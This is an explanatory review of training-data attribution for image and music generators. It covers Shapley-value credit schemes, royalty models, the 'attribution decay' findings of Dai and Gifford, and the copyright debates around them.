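Unlike influence-function scores, Shapley values also count combinations in which an image's near-duplicates are missing. If any one of 20 lighthouse photographs is enough for the model to learn the lighthouse, each has a Shapley value of 1/20, and together they receive the full credit of 1. A group's total is its share of the credit, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing the group. If one agency owns ten of the photographs, its total is 1/2, but removing those ten changes nothing.

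However, the rule gives more credit to agencies with more photographs. If one agency has 19 of the photographs and another has one, they receive 19/20 and 1/20, although either collection would have been enough. If the players were agencies instead of images, each agency would receive half. Whether 19 nearly identical photographs deserve 19 times the pay of one is a question of fairness, which is settled under the five conditions by the assumption that credit belongs to images.

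Contributors can also gain credit by uploading copies. Suppose only one photographer has a picture of the lighthouse, and someone else uploads 20 copies of it. By the same calculation, the copier receives 20/21 of the credit under Lee and colleagues' rule, compared with 1/2 if the two contributors were the players. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates before scoring, but say that defending against both copying and splitting remains an open problem for performance measures in general.

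The calculation also requires training many models. Lee and colleagues rewrite a group's value as its proportional share of the total gain plus a correction. A group with 10% of the images starts with 10% of the gain, and gets more if training sets with more of its images do better. For large training sets, they estimate the correction by swapping one member of the group for one outsider and measuring the change in performance. Under their assumptions, the number of measurements grows slightly faster than the number of images $n$. Estimating every image's value and adding up the values takes roughly $n^2$ measurements to reach the same accuracy. But each measurement normally requires training a model, so even the faster method would take tens of thousands of training runs for CIFAR-10.

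They first tested it on artificial games with 64 to 256 players, where they could calculate the exact answer. When each method was allowed 20,000 measurements, it was more accurate overall than seven existing methods.

In a small image experiment, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 30 logos from each of four brands, then divided the Google and Sprite logos each into accounts of 20 and 10 images. When the accounts were the players, the split raised the combined shares of Google and Sprite, and they overtook Vodafone even for pictures requested as "A logo by Vodafone". The shares hardly changed when the images were the players.

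A second experiment shows that the choice of grouping can greatly affect the results even when nobody is trying to cheat. Lee and colleagues predicted the progression of diabetes in 442 people and grouped the training data by every combination of sex, age and body-mass index. They added up the values of all groups within each age band. When groups were the players, young, middle-aged and old people each came first under at least one grouping, but when individuals were the players, the young always came first. Adding up individual values also suits overlapping groups, because a person's value can count towards both an age band and a weight band without being computed twice.

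Training a generator on a handful of images may produce nothing meaningful, yet the Shapley value gives a lot of weight to small combinations. Lee and colleagues pad small training sets with uninformative data, such as examples with shuffled labels, to reach a minimum size. The filler and the minimum size could affect the values, so people would have to agree on both before using the values for payment.

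### Credit for a whole model

So far $v$ has described the ability to make one picture. *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* instead divides credit for properties of everything a model generates. It treats contributors, not single images, as the players, in three settings:

- On CIFAR-20, a set of 20 classes from CIFAR-100, each class stands for one labeller. The property is the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier is confident about each generated image and the images cover many classes.
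- On CelebA-HQ, the contributors are 50 celebrities. The property is how evenly the generated faces are spread over 20 clusters, as a measure of demographic diversity.
- On ArtBench, the contributors are 258 Post-Impressionist artists. The property is an automatic aesthetic score, taken at the 90th percentile of 50 generated images.

Retraining a generator for many combinations of 258 artists would take too long, so the researchers shrink the full model by deleting its smallest weights and fine-tune it briefly on everyone's data. For each sampled combination of contributors, they fine-tune this smaller model for another 200 to 1,000 steps on only those contributors' data, generate images and measure the property. They then fit the Shapley values by weighted regression. Each combination took 10 to 23 minutes, 5 to 19 times faster than retraining and generating with the full model.

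To test the scores, they trained models on 100 new combinations, each with half of the contributors, and computed the linear datamodeling score:

| Contributor scores | CIFAR-20 | CelebA-HQ | ArtBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from the smaller model | 61.5% | 26.3% | 61.4% |
| Leaving out one contributor at a time | 30.7% | −1.2% | 3.7% |
| Best similarity measure | 11.3% | 21.7% | 14.6% |
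| D-TRAK, summed by contributor | 10.9% | −27.2% | 11.3% |
| Average aesthetic score of an artist's paintings | not applicable | not applicable | 24.9% |

The Shapley values did best throughout, but the test favors them because their regression fits scores that add up to the measured property, and the linear datamodeling score tests for the same thing. D-TRAK estimates effects on single generated images and was not designed to predict diversity or beauty. The poor results for leaving out one artist are still informative. An artist supplied on average about 19 of the 5,000 paintings, so the effect of removing one is probably too small to distinguish from noise.

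The effects on ArtBench were small even for large groups. Removing the top 40% of artists, about 100 people, lowered the aesthetic score by 1.9%. Removing the 40% whose paintings had the highest average aesthetic scores lowered it by 1.3%. The effect was much larger on CIFAR-20, where removing the top 40% of contributors lowered the Inception Score by 23%.

The chosen property largely determines who gets credit. On CelebA-HQ, the top celebrities tended to come from smaller demographic clusters, which makes sense if the aim is diversity. On ArtBench, the top artists painted in more vivid colours. An artist known for muted colours could influence many pictures and still earn little credit under this measure.

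Lu, Gadgil and colleagues later ran the same method on somewhat different models and measures. It scored 40.0% for the Inception Score on CIFAR-20 and 18.9% on ArtBench. For the distance between generated and real images, another measure of image quality, it scored −14.1% on CIFAR-20, which is worse than a random ranking. Among other differences from the original test, the captions now named the artists and the ArtBench measure was the average aesthetic score, so this wasn't an exact replication. Still, the results suggest that the method's success depends a good deal on the set-up.

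The paper's own method, SurrogateSHAP, trains no new models. To estimate what a generator would do if it had learned from only some of the artists, it runs the full model on only those artists' prompts. It then fits a set of decision trees to the results and calculates Shapley values from the trees. On the same three tests, it scored 79.7%, 39.0% and 51.2%.

The shortcut assumes that the pictures generated for one artist's name stay about the same when other artists leave the training set. If the model learned most of what it uses for Post-Impressionism from other painters, an artist may still get credit for beautiful pictures generated from prompts with their name. Lu, Gadgil and colleagues' comparison with real training can't fully rule this out, because their trained models also received only the remaining artists' prompts. Part of the agreement between the shortcut and real training may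 therefore come from which names were in the prompts.

One of their applications avoids this concern by checking the result by retraining. A generator of skin images had learned a false link between a patient's sex and melanoma, with a correlation of 0.21. Among ten hospitals, the scores pointed to one whose photographs often contained dark hairs. After retraining without that hospital's photographs, the correlation fell to almost zero.

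### Credit for one picture

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose dividing the payment for each generated picture. They set

$$v(S)=\log p_S(x)$$

where $p_S(x)$ is the probability that a model trained on the data of the owners in $S$ gives to the picture $x$. Each owner receives their Shapley value divided by the sum of all the values. In one test, the owners were Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. The base model had learned from the other artists in the WikiArt collection, and the researchers fine-tuned it on combinations of the four. The largest share went to the painter whose style the picture imitated, and pictures in a mixed style gave credit to the painters involved.

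If we measure a model by its average log-probability over many pictures, then by linearity an owner's credit for the model equals the average of their credits for the individual pictures. A platform could therefore work out each owner's share for a sample of its pictures and pay them according to their average share, which is roughly what Wang, Deng and colleagues suggest. Averaging doesn't work for the Inception Score or for diversity, because these depend on the whole collection of pictures.

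Dividing each owner's score by the total hides how much the owners contributed overall, as a ranking without a scale does. When Wang, Deng and colleagues asked for pictures in styles that belonged to none of the four owners, the shares were nearly equal. They see this as a good result because no owner gets a disproportionate amount. But each owner would collect about a quarter of the money for a picture their data had barely influenced. It would make more sense to scale the payment by how much the owners' data raised the picture's probability above its probability under the base model.

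Wang, Deng and colleagues replace negative values with zero, presumably because nobody expects to pay for having contributed. This makes it profitable again for owners to split their images between accounts, even with single images as the players. Suppose one owner's good images have a total value of 0.8 and their bad images −0.3, while a second owner's images total 0.5. The owners' totals are equal, so each gets half. If the first owner moves the bad images to another account, that account counts as zero, and the first owner's share rises to 0.8 out of 1.3, or 62%.

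Scores for one output may also include credit for the whole model. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, studied this in music generators. They computed gradient scores for 30,000 ten-second recordings and 480 generated pieces, and split each score into three parts:

$$z_{it}=z_i^{\text{all}}+z_{i,c(t)}^{\text{cluster}}+z_{it}^{\text{specific}}$$

Here $z_i^{\text{all}}$ is recording $i$'s average score over all generated pieces, and the middle term is what the recording adds for the cluster containing piece $t$. The rest is specific to the piece. When the score was a simple product of gradients, the part common to all pieces made up 11% to 40% of the variation, depending on the generator. With TRAK, that share was 2% to 4%.

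To check that the common part reflects real influence, they removed the 10% of recordings that scored highest on it and fine-tuned the model again. This lowered the likelihood of the generated pieces more than removing a random 10% did, so these recordings evidently matter to the model in general. But if a platform based royalties on the raw scores, part of every payment would go to these recordings, whatever people asked for. A one-off training fee seems a better way to pay for the common part, with royalties for the rest.

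### Paying by score

Recent proposals take up the question of how to pay when the scores are unreliable. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, consider a music platform that pays each creator a fixed fee plus a royalty based on the score of their whole catalogue. The royalty rate depends on how well the estimated contribution $\hat a$ tracks the true one $a^*$:

$$\text{royalty rate}=\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{\text{Cov}(\hat a,a^*)}{\text{Var}(\hat a)}$$

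with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The number $\alpha$ measures how much the creator dislikes an uncertain income. If the second fraction is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 2, the royalty rate is 5% and most of the pay comes from the fixed fee.

One study measured the accuracy of creators' attribution scores by fine-tuning an audio diffusion model on 22 artists' catalogues, then repeating the fine-tuning without each catalogue in turn. The two methods tested, D-TRAK and an influence-function method called EKFAC, ranked the creators about equally well. But their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000, and some creators had positive scores under one method and negative scores under the other. A common factor would cancel out if creators split a fixed pool of money in proportion to their scores, but it would change the payments if each creator's royalty were a score multiplied by revenue.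 Opposite signs would matter in both cases.

At most one of the 22 creators had scores accurate enough for royalties to work better than a fixed fee. In this market model, accuracy would have to improve 25- to 40-fold to achieve half of the possible benefit. Some of the apparent inaccuracy may come from the reference, which seems to use one training run per catalogue. But for now the results favour licensing fees, which many music deals already use.

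Better scores alone wouldn't necessarily lead platforms to pay royalties. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues show that a platform interested only in profit would choose a fixed fee, because with royalties it would have to compensate creators for taking on risk. In their model, the platform pays royalties only if someone, such as a regulator, wants pay to depend on contribution.

*AME* (2026) objects that existing methods mostly credit training data, although model builders and prompt writers also contribute. Adding them as players would leave less credit for artists, perhaps much less, because every picture requires a model and a prompt.

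A more serious objection is that the company being charged controls the model and could alter it to pay less. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 20 books, 15 that earned money for their authors and five that were free to use. For each point in the generated text, they paid the 1,000 highest-scoring training passages equally. They then trained the model further on the 15 paid books and made it partly unlearn the free ones. Under TRAK, the authors' share fell from 72 cents of each dollar to 26. Under another gradient method, LoGra, it fell to 60.

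This works because a passage that the model already predicts well has a small gradient, so it tends to get a low score. More training on the authors' books shrinks their gradients, and unlearning the free books enlarges the gradients of those books. The model's text still resembled the right book, and a language model judge recognised it more often than before (82% compared with 67%). However, the model's accuracy in predicting the next piece of the authors' unseen text fell from 68% to 48%, so the trick would leave the company with a worse model. Further training on the authors' books alone did less damage, but it lowered the authors' share by only 7% to 9%.

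Keating and colleagues did not test image generators. TRAK also uses the gradients of training images to score a diffusion model, so a similar manipulation might work there. Scores from retraining should be harder to manipulate this way, because a model trained without the authors' books would still be worse at imitating them.

Even accurate and honest scores could have effects that artists don't want. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of a stock-picture platform with two creators, one producing better work than the other. The platform sells their pictures and also an image generator trained on them. Without payment for training, the platform has to keep the weaker creator's sales high enough that this creator doesn't leave and withdraw the training data. If the platform shares the generator's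 revenue, it can raise the price of the creators' pictures until the generator takes all of the weaker creator's customers, and that creator stays only to supply training data.

In this model, both creators earn more, while customers are worse off. The outcome could still be bad for artists if they care about having an audience as well as income. The model has only two creators and its conclusions depend on its assumptions about prices, but the effect occurs even when attribution is accurate.

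Luo and colleagues also compare two ways to split the generator's revenue among creators. One gives every creator an equal share, a scheme inspired by Shutterstock's fund for its contributors. The other weights each share by how much the creator's work improves the generator. Equal shares can keep a creator on the platform even if their pictures add little. With weighted shares, such a creator may earn too little to stay, and the platform then loses their pictures as training data.

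## Can an image be traced to an artist or a person when the training set is large?

Paying artists for their influence on a picture makes sense only if their work influenced it, and when the training set is large, it often seems not to have. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) could often remove all of any one artist's works, or all the photographs of any one person, from the training set and still generate nearly the same picture. The more images a generator learns from, the less its pictures change when any one part of the data is missing, a trend they call attribution decay.

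This trend is well supported for single images, but less so for artists. A generated picture that hardly changes when any one artist's work is left out of the training set may still depend on the work of many artists together.

### A generator that comes apart

Testing 744 artists by retraining takes 744 new models. Dai and Gifford avoid this with a diffusion ensemble, a generator made of several diffusion models that train separately on different parts of the data. At each denoising step, the program averages the predictions of these components:

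$$\varepsilon_{\text{ens}}(x_t,t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\varepsilon_{\theta_j}(x_t,t)$$

A procedure called ablation removes an artist by switching off every component that trained on the artist's work and averaging the others. The remaining components never trained on that work, so nothing needs to be estimated or unlearned.

The difficulty is to remove one artist without losing others. Suppose there are four components and each artist's work goes to two of them. There are six possible pairs, so four components can handle six artists:

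| Artist | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Component 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | | |
| B | yes | | yes | |
| C | yes | | | yes |
| D | | yes | yes | |
| E | | yes | | yes |
| F | | | yes | yes |

To remove A, we switch off components 1 and 2. Component 3 was trained on B, D and F, and component 4 on C, E and F, so only A is gone. This works whenever each artist has a different set of components and all the sets are the same size, because then no set can contain another.

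The number of possible sets is largest when each contains half of the components, and it grows quickly as components are added. Twelve components have 924 sets of six, enough for 744 artists, while eleven have only 462 sets of five. Dai and Gifford use more components than they need. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes an ensemble of 24 components for 744 artists and one of 22 for 2,108 artists. Each component was trained on about half of the training set.

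On a standard measure of realism, the ensembles scored about as well as single diffusion models trained on the same images, though the pictures from the 744-artist ensemble were noticeably blurrier. The removal may also be incomplete, because the art generators in the 2024 version worked on images compressed by a network from Stable Diffusion, which may have been trained on some of the same paintings. This probably matters little, since the network only converts pictures to and from the compressed form.

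### The counterfactual radius

Dai and Gifford use the word "unit" for whatever they remove at once: a single image, all images of one person, or all works by one artist. They generate a picture $y$, then generate it again from the same random noise without each unit in turn. The counterfactual radius is the largest change that results:

$$\text{CR}(y)=\max_i\, d(y,\,y_{-i})$$

Here $y_{-i}$ is the version without unit $i$, and $d$ is a distance between images. One choice of $d$ scales the images to the same size and compares them pixel by pixel. Another compares their embeddings in OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP, to measure changes in what the images show. If the radius is small, no single unit made much difference.

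A LOGO score based on the ELBO instead measures how well the reduced model accounts for the original picture. Dai and Gifford (2023), in *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, point out that a reduced model could turn the same noise into a completely different picture and still be just as likely to produce the original from other noise. A large radius therefore doesn't prove that the model needed the unit to make such a picture.

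The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. A style can have a large ELBO score for a picture with a tiny radius, because the ELBO adds up tiny changes over the whole image.

### What happens as training sets grow

The main experiment used 24 ensembles, trained on 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections of digits, clothing, small photographs, celebrity faces and art. For each ensemble, Dai and Gifford generated 25 to 100 pictures and averaged their radii. The averages fell as the training sets grew, roughly following a power law, which is a straight line on log-log axes. The line explained 85% of the variation for pixel distances ($R^2=0.85$) but only 59% for OpenCLIP distances, so other differences between the collections evidently matter.

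They also compared the smallest and largest training sets for each kind of unit:

| Unit | Ensembles | Chance of so large a drop if size made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Single image | 16 | below $10^{-4}$ |
| All images of one person | 6 | below $10^{-53}$ |
| All works of one artist | 2 | below $10^{-22}$ |

The p-value in the last row makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. With only two ensembles, the row compares a generator trained on 1,336 images by 744 artists with one trained on 50,000 images by 2,108 artists. The first set comes from MetFaces, a collection of faces cropped from works in the Metropolitan Museum, and the second from ArtBench, which covers many subjects and styles. In the 2024 version, the second generator also used a larger network. We can conclude from the p-value that the two generators' pictures have different radii, but not that the number of images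 caused the difference.

The effect of removing one artist also varies a lot from picture to picture. Dai and Gifford's best-known illustration shows a portrait from the smaller generator beside the versions produced when each of the 744 artists is left out in turn, and they all look much alike. But for another picture from a model of the same size, the closest training image was a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing Campin's works changed the picture considerably. With 50,000 artworks in the training set, a generated landscape most resembled a painting by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's works left it largely the same.

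The strictest test for calling a picture unattributable is a radius of exactly zero. This is practically impossible with ordinary colour images, so Dai and Gifford looked for it in a generator whose digits were purely black and white. They found it in 14 of 3,731 pictures, or 0.4%, even though a zero radius was easier to get in this test than usual. In the 2024 description, the generator had 20 components and the digits were split randomly into 190 units, the number of possible pairs of components. Removing a unit switched off two components instead of half of them, so it disturbed the generator much less.

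For everything else, "unattributable" means that the change is too small to matter, and the 2024 version accepts that the threshold depends on the context. It extends its line to 100 million training images and gets a radius of about 7 in pixel distance, which it describes as imperceptible. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over the picture, each colour value shifts by about 0.016, or 4 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. But 100 million images is about 600 times the size of the largest training set tested.

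### Is it an artefact of the ensemble?

Switching off the components trained on an artist's work also affects what the generator learned from other artists. In the four-component example, F's work was in half of the components before the removal and is in both of those that remain. The work of B, C, D and E is still in half. We calculate that with 22 components and each artist in 11 of them, another artist's work is usually in 4 to 7 of the 11 that remain.

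An early experiment suggests how large these side effects can be. In 2023, Dai and Gifford built an ensemble of seven components for seven classes of handwritten digits. Removing a class left four components running. When they removed the class of the generated digit, the new version belonged to a different class 93% of the time, compared with 43% when they removed some other class. They couldn't separate the influence of the other digits from the effect of having fewer components, which should be milder with 22 components.

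Side effects of this kind usually make the radius larger, so a small radius still puts a rough upper limit on the effect the missing artist's work could have had. The radius fell as training sets grew, even though larger sets mostly had more units to remove. Because the radius is a maximum, having more units gave side effects more chances to raise it through one large change.

The power-law trend may partly reflect components that agree more as the training set grows. Two models trained on different halves of a very large collection should learn nearly the same thing, so switching off half of the components should change the picture less as the collection grows, whichever artist is missing. One could check this by switching off random halves that match no artist and measuring how much the picture changes.

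Dai and Gifford ran several other checks, each comparing the radii for a small and a large training set:

| Check | Images | Smallest set | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining instead of ablation | digits | 256 | 1,024 |
| Generating from text prompts | celebrities | 712 | 162,770 |
| Generating from class labels | digits | 256 | 8,192 |
| Always removing 1 of 96 equal parts | digits | 256 | 8,192 |
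| Equal number of passes through the data | celebrities | 10,627 | 162,770 |

The radius fell significantly in every row for both distances. It also fell with two other distance measures, LPIPS and DINOv2, whereas the 2024 version found only a weak trend with DINOv2 (p = 0.06).

Retraining is the most direct check. Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models, one on each full set of digits and one for every image left out of either set. The decay also appeared in these models, so ensembles alone can't be the cause. But 1,024 digits are a very small training set, and ablation and retraining could show the same trend without identifying the same images.

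The fourth check tests whether the radius might shrink only because the removals do, since removing one image from 256 is a much larger change than removing one from 8,192. Dai and Gifford split the digits into 96 random parts, so that removing a part took away about 3 images from the smallest training set and about 85 from the largest. The radius still fell, so having more data evidently matters in itself. However, a random part contains the same kinds of digits as the rest. I would expect removing a part that contained all the sevens to matter however large the training set was.

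The text prompts described celebrity photographs, so no experiment tested a prompt for a picture in a named artist's style, which is probably the case artists care about most. If we remove everything by a painter whose name appears in the captions from the training set, the model may lose the meaning of the name as well as the pictures, and other painters' work can't easily replace that meaning.

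### When the closest match is the wrong one

Dai and Gifford also measured how often the most similar training image comes from the wrong artist or person. They reasoned that if an artist's work was the source of a picture, a version generated without that work should no longer resemble it more than it resembles other artists' work.

Let $p_1$ be the share of pictures whose closest match stays with the same unit after that unit's removal. The match can also change for unrelated reasons, so they remove a random other unit for comparison and call the share that stays the same $p_2$. The false attribution rate is

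$$\text{FAR}=\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

with a maximum of 1. Suppose that out of 100 pictures, 60 still match the same artist after we remove that artist's work, and 80 still match after we remove someone else's. The rate is $0.60/0.80=0.75$, so we would judge three quarters of the matches to be false. With only 100 pictures, which is what Dai and Gifford used for each of the 24 ensembles, the 95% confidence interval in this example would run from about 0.55 to 1.

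The rates tended to rise with the size of the training set. The clearest evidence comes from two series of 62 ensembles, one trained on digits and the other on clothing, with 1,024 pictures for each ensemble. The rate rose almost steadily in both series, but faster in one than in the other.

A match is "false" here only in the sense that the picture would have resembled the artist's work even if the model had never seen that work, because the model can learn the same thing from other images. The formula also assumes that removing a true source always changes the match. If an artist's work made the picture slightly more similar to it, but didn't change which artist was closest, the match would count as false.

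Finding lookalikes can make a method seem convincing, but it doesn't show that the method's estimates agree with retraining. In 2024, Dai and Gifford took 384 digits and checked whether the eight most influential ones for a generated picture included any of the eight most similar. The two groups overlapped for 272 of 1,024 pictures with ablation and 283 with retraining, compared with about 159 by chance. A faster method, which estimates the effect of each removal from tiny changes in the components' weights, produced an overlap for 838. It may filter out some of the noise in real removals, or it may just tend to pick out lookalikes.

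### No change, or no contribution?

The model learned from the lighthouse photographs and the interchangeable artists, even though the picture would be the same if any one of them were removed. They are counterexamples to Dai and Gifford's argument that a piece of data didn't affect a picture if the picture stays the same without it. The radius shows only whether any one unit was necessary for the picture.

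Dai and Gifford conjecture that redundancy causes the decay, because important features are spread over many training images and the model can do without any one of them. If they are right, attribution decay is strong evidence that artists are replaceable but weak evidence about whether they contributed. Removing duplicates from the training data might then make pictures easier to trace. They would also expect the same decay in other kinds of model, since the redundancy is in the data.

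The best technical response so far is *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) by Murata, Takida and colleagues, who also developed GUDA. They built a generator from Stable Diffusion XL, a public text-to-image model, and nine small add-on networks. Each add-on was trained on synthetic images from a single source. Four of the sources were virtual artists and five were invented characters. A fixed rule sets the strength of each add-on based on the prompt. To remove a source, they delete its add-on and apply the same rule to the others.

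Deleting a character named in the prompt removed it from every picture. When two artists covered the same subject, deleting one usually produced pictures in the other's style. For two characters with added near-duplicates, removing the character from the picture required deleting both the original and its near-duplicate. Deleting only one raised the loss on the picture by less than half as much as deleting both, so testing them one at a time would miss part of their joint effect.

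The named characters suggest that a source with distinctive content can remain traceable even when the underlying model was trained on a huge collection. But tracing is easy with this generator because each source has its own add-on and the prompts name the characters. Tracing these sources also doesn't help the artists whose work was used to train Stable Diffusion XL, because that model never changes.

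Murata and colleagues also question what an ensemble shows after a removal. If Dai and Gifford had never had an artist's work, they would presumably have built a full ensemble of 22 components from the other artists, whereas ablation leaves about 11. Ablation removes the artist's influence, but it doesn't produce the generator that would have existed without that artist's work. In every test of the add-on design, the reduced generator was bit-for-bit identical to one assembled without the source.

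Their design also lets whoever sets the credit rule partly choose how credit is divided. When two artists covered the same subject, changing one setting of the rule, with the add-ons unchanged, moved the average credit from an equal split towards the artist who already had more weight. A platform could use this setting to spread payments more evenly, or to favour the artists it pays least.

### Styles, classes and other large groups

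None of the 24 ensembles used a style or an object class as the unit. Dai and Gifford say that their results don't rule out attribution to larger sets of data. The whole training set is always responsible for the picture, so the picture must become traceable again at some level above the single artist, though Dai and Gifford don't know which level.

Their earlier work suggests that object classes are large enough for attribution. The 2023 experiment used digits, and the 2024 version compared ablation with retraining for whole classes of digits and clothing. In both experiments, removing a class made the generator produce far fewer pictures of it.

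Group size alone may explain much of the difference. An average artist in ArtBench supplies about 0.05% of the images. A style in UnlearnCanvas makes up 1.6% of its dataset, some 35 times as much, and a CIFAR-10 class makes up 10%. The images of a removed style or class are also harder to replace than those of a removed artist, since no other group has the same style or class.

The ensembles can't easily fill this gap. Removing one artist switches off half of the components, and removing a second switches off about half of the rest. Of 22 components, about 5 or 6 remain after removing two artists, and one or two after removing four. Some other artists may then have no component left. To test what happens without any Impressionists, one would have to group them as a single unit before training. The 2024 version acknowledges that it doesn't consider removing several sources together.

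Attribution methods that rank groups, such as GUDA, avoid this problem, but their rankings don't show the size of the effect. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* ranks single images and counts how many of the highest-ranked ones share a shape, colour or style with the generated picture. In one test, a generator trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles had to draw red triangles. On average, 93% of the method's top ten images had the right shape or colour. The method sorted the images well, but its score would be the same even if deleting all ten left the generated triangle unchanged.

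According to Dai and Gifford, researchers can report progress in attribution while single sources become untraceable, because they usually test a method by deleting many high-scoring images at once. Such a test can succeed even if no single image or artist matters.

### Memorised images

Averages can hide the few pictures that do have a clear source. Dai and Gifford note that commercial models trained on about a billion images produce a near-identical copy of a training image about once in every million pictures. At that rate, the 100 pictures they generated with an ensemble would almost certainly include no copies. A service that makes ten million pictures a day would produce about ten.

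An ensemble may also be less likely to copy than an ordinary generator, because each training image is withheld from half of its components, and their predictions pull the average away from an exact copy. If so, results from ensembles underestimate how often ordinary models produce traceable pictures.

If the same photograph appears on many websites and each website is a unit, even a copy of it might pass the removal test. The radius could then be small even though anyone would recognise the picture as the photograph.

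The same limits apply to privacy. Dai and Gifford see attribution decay as a natural protection for people in the training data, because a generated face often doesn't depend on any one of them. But the radius describes only the pictures that someone has checked, so it doesn't give the guarantee of differential privacy, which limits the effect of one person's data on every possible output. A low average also doesn't protect a person whose photograph the model has memorised.

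### Copyright and the reaction of artists

To win a copyright case, an artist generally has to show that the defendant had access to the work and copied from it. Dai and Gifford write that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access" if the training set is large enough. A developer could generate many pictures, measure each one's radius and publish only those with a small radius. In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), Gifford said that companies need methods like this to show that their outputs don't derive from particular people or works.

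This reading of access is doubtful, because access normally concerns whether the copier had an opportunity to see the work. A developer who trained a model on a painting had that opportunity, regardless of what the model would have produced without it. Similarly, someone who copies one of 20 identical posters can't defend themselves by saying they could have copied another.

To measure the radius this way, a company would also have to build its generator as an ensemble from the start, which Dai and Gifford estimated in 2023 might take 10 to 50 times the resources. The test would then show that the generator doesn't depend on any single artist, but not that it doesn't depend on all of them together.

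James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, draws a more modest conclusion. He told MIT that working attribution would show whether a similarity comes from copying or coincidence. The paper gives reason to think attribution will fail for the models people care about, so courts will need other ways to assess copying. This leaves open what those ways are and who would win in court.

Some press coverage went further than the evidence. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* called this proof impossible, but the paper's title says only that outputs are "often" unattributable. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) gave the example of a model that might still produce something like a Picasso after all of Picasso's work was removed from its training data, a case that Dai and Gifford's experiments don't test.

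Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, written for people who license photographs, explains that if a generated picture is recognisably a certain painting, the information came from the training data. Removing the original file still leaves reproductions, crops and descriptions of it. In Yavuz's (2026) *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Dai makes a similar point about David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash*. A model trained without Hockney's paintings might still learn something similar from parodies and glimpses of the picture elsewhere. Removing the group of images an artist made therefore doesn't remove everything the artist contributed.

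Yavuz, an artist, doubts that anyone will accept the finding as proof that taking artists' work is fine if it happens on a massive scale. Dai also sees the irony, saying "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is." Dai added that the model wouldn't exist if every artist withdrew their work. A company could still be liable for how it trained the model, even if no output can be traced.

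Kaptur advises artists to stop relying on side-by-side comparisons and argue instead that generated pictures are destroying the market for their work. This argument doesn't require tracing a picture, because the evidence would be licensing rates and sales. American judges disagree about the argument. In June 2025, one rejected it in a case against Anthropic. Two days later, another wrote that the argument would often decide such cases, but ruled for Meta because the writers suing it hadn't presented evidence of market harm.

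Kaptur also concludes that any payment scheme needs signed records, made before training, of what the developer licensed and what it used without a license. These records can't show how much each artist influenced a picture, but they would be enough for a licensing fee, which depends only on whose work went into the training set.
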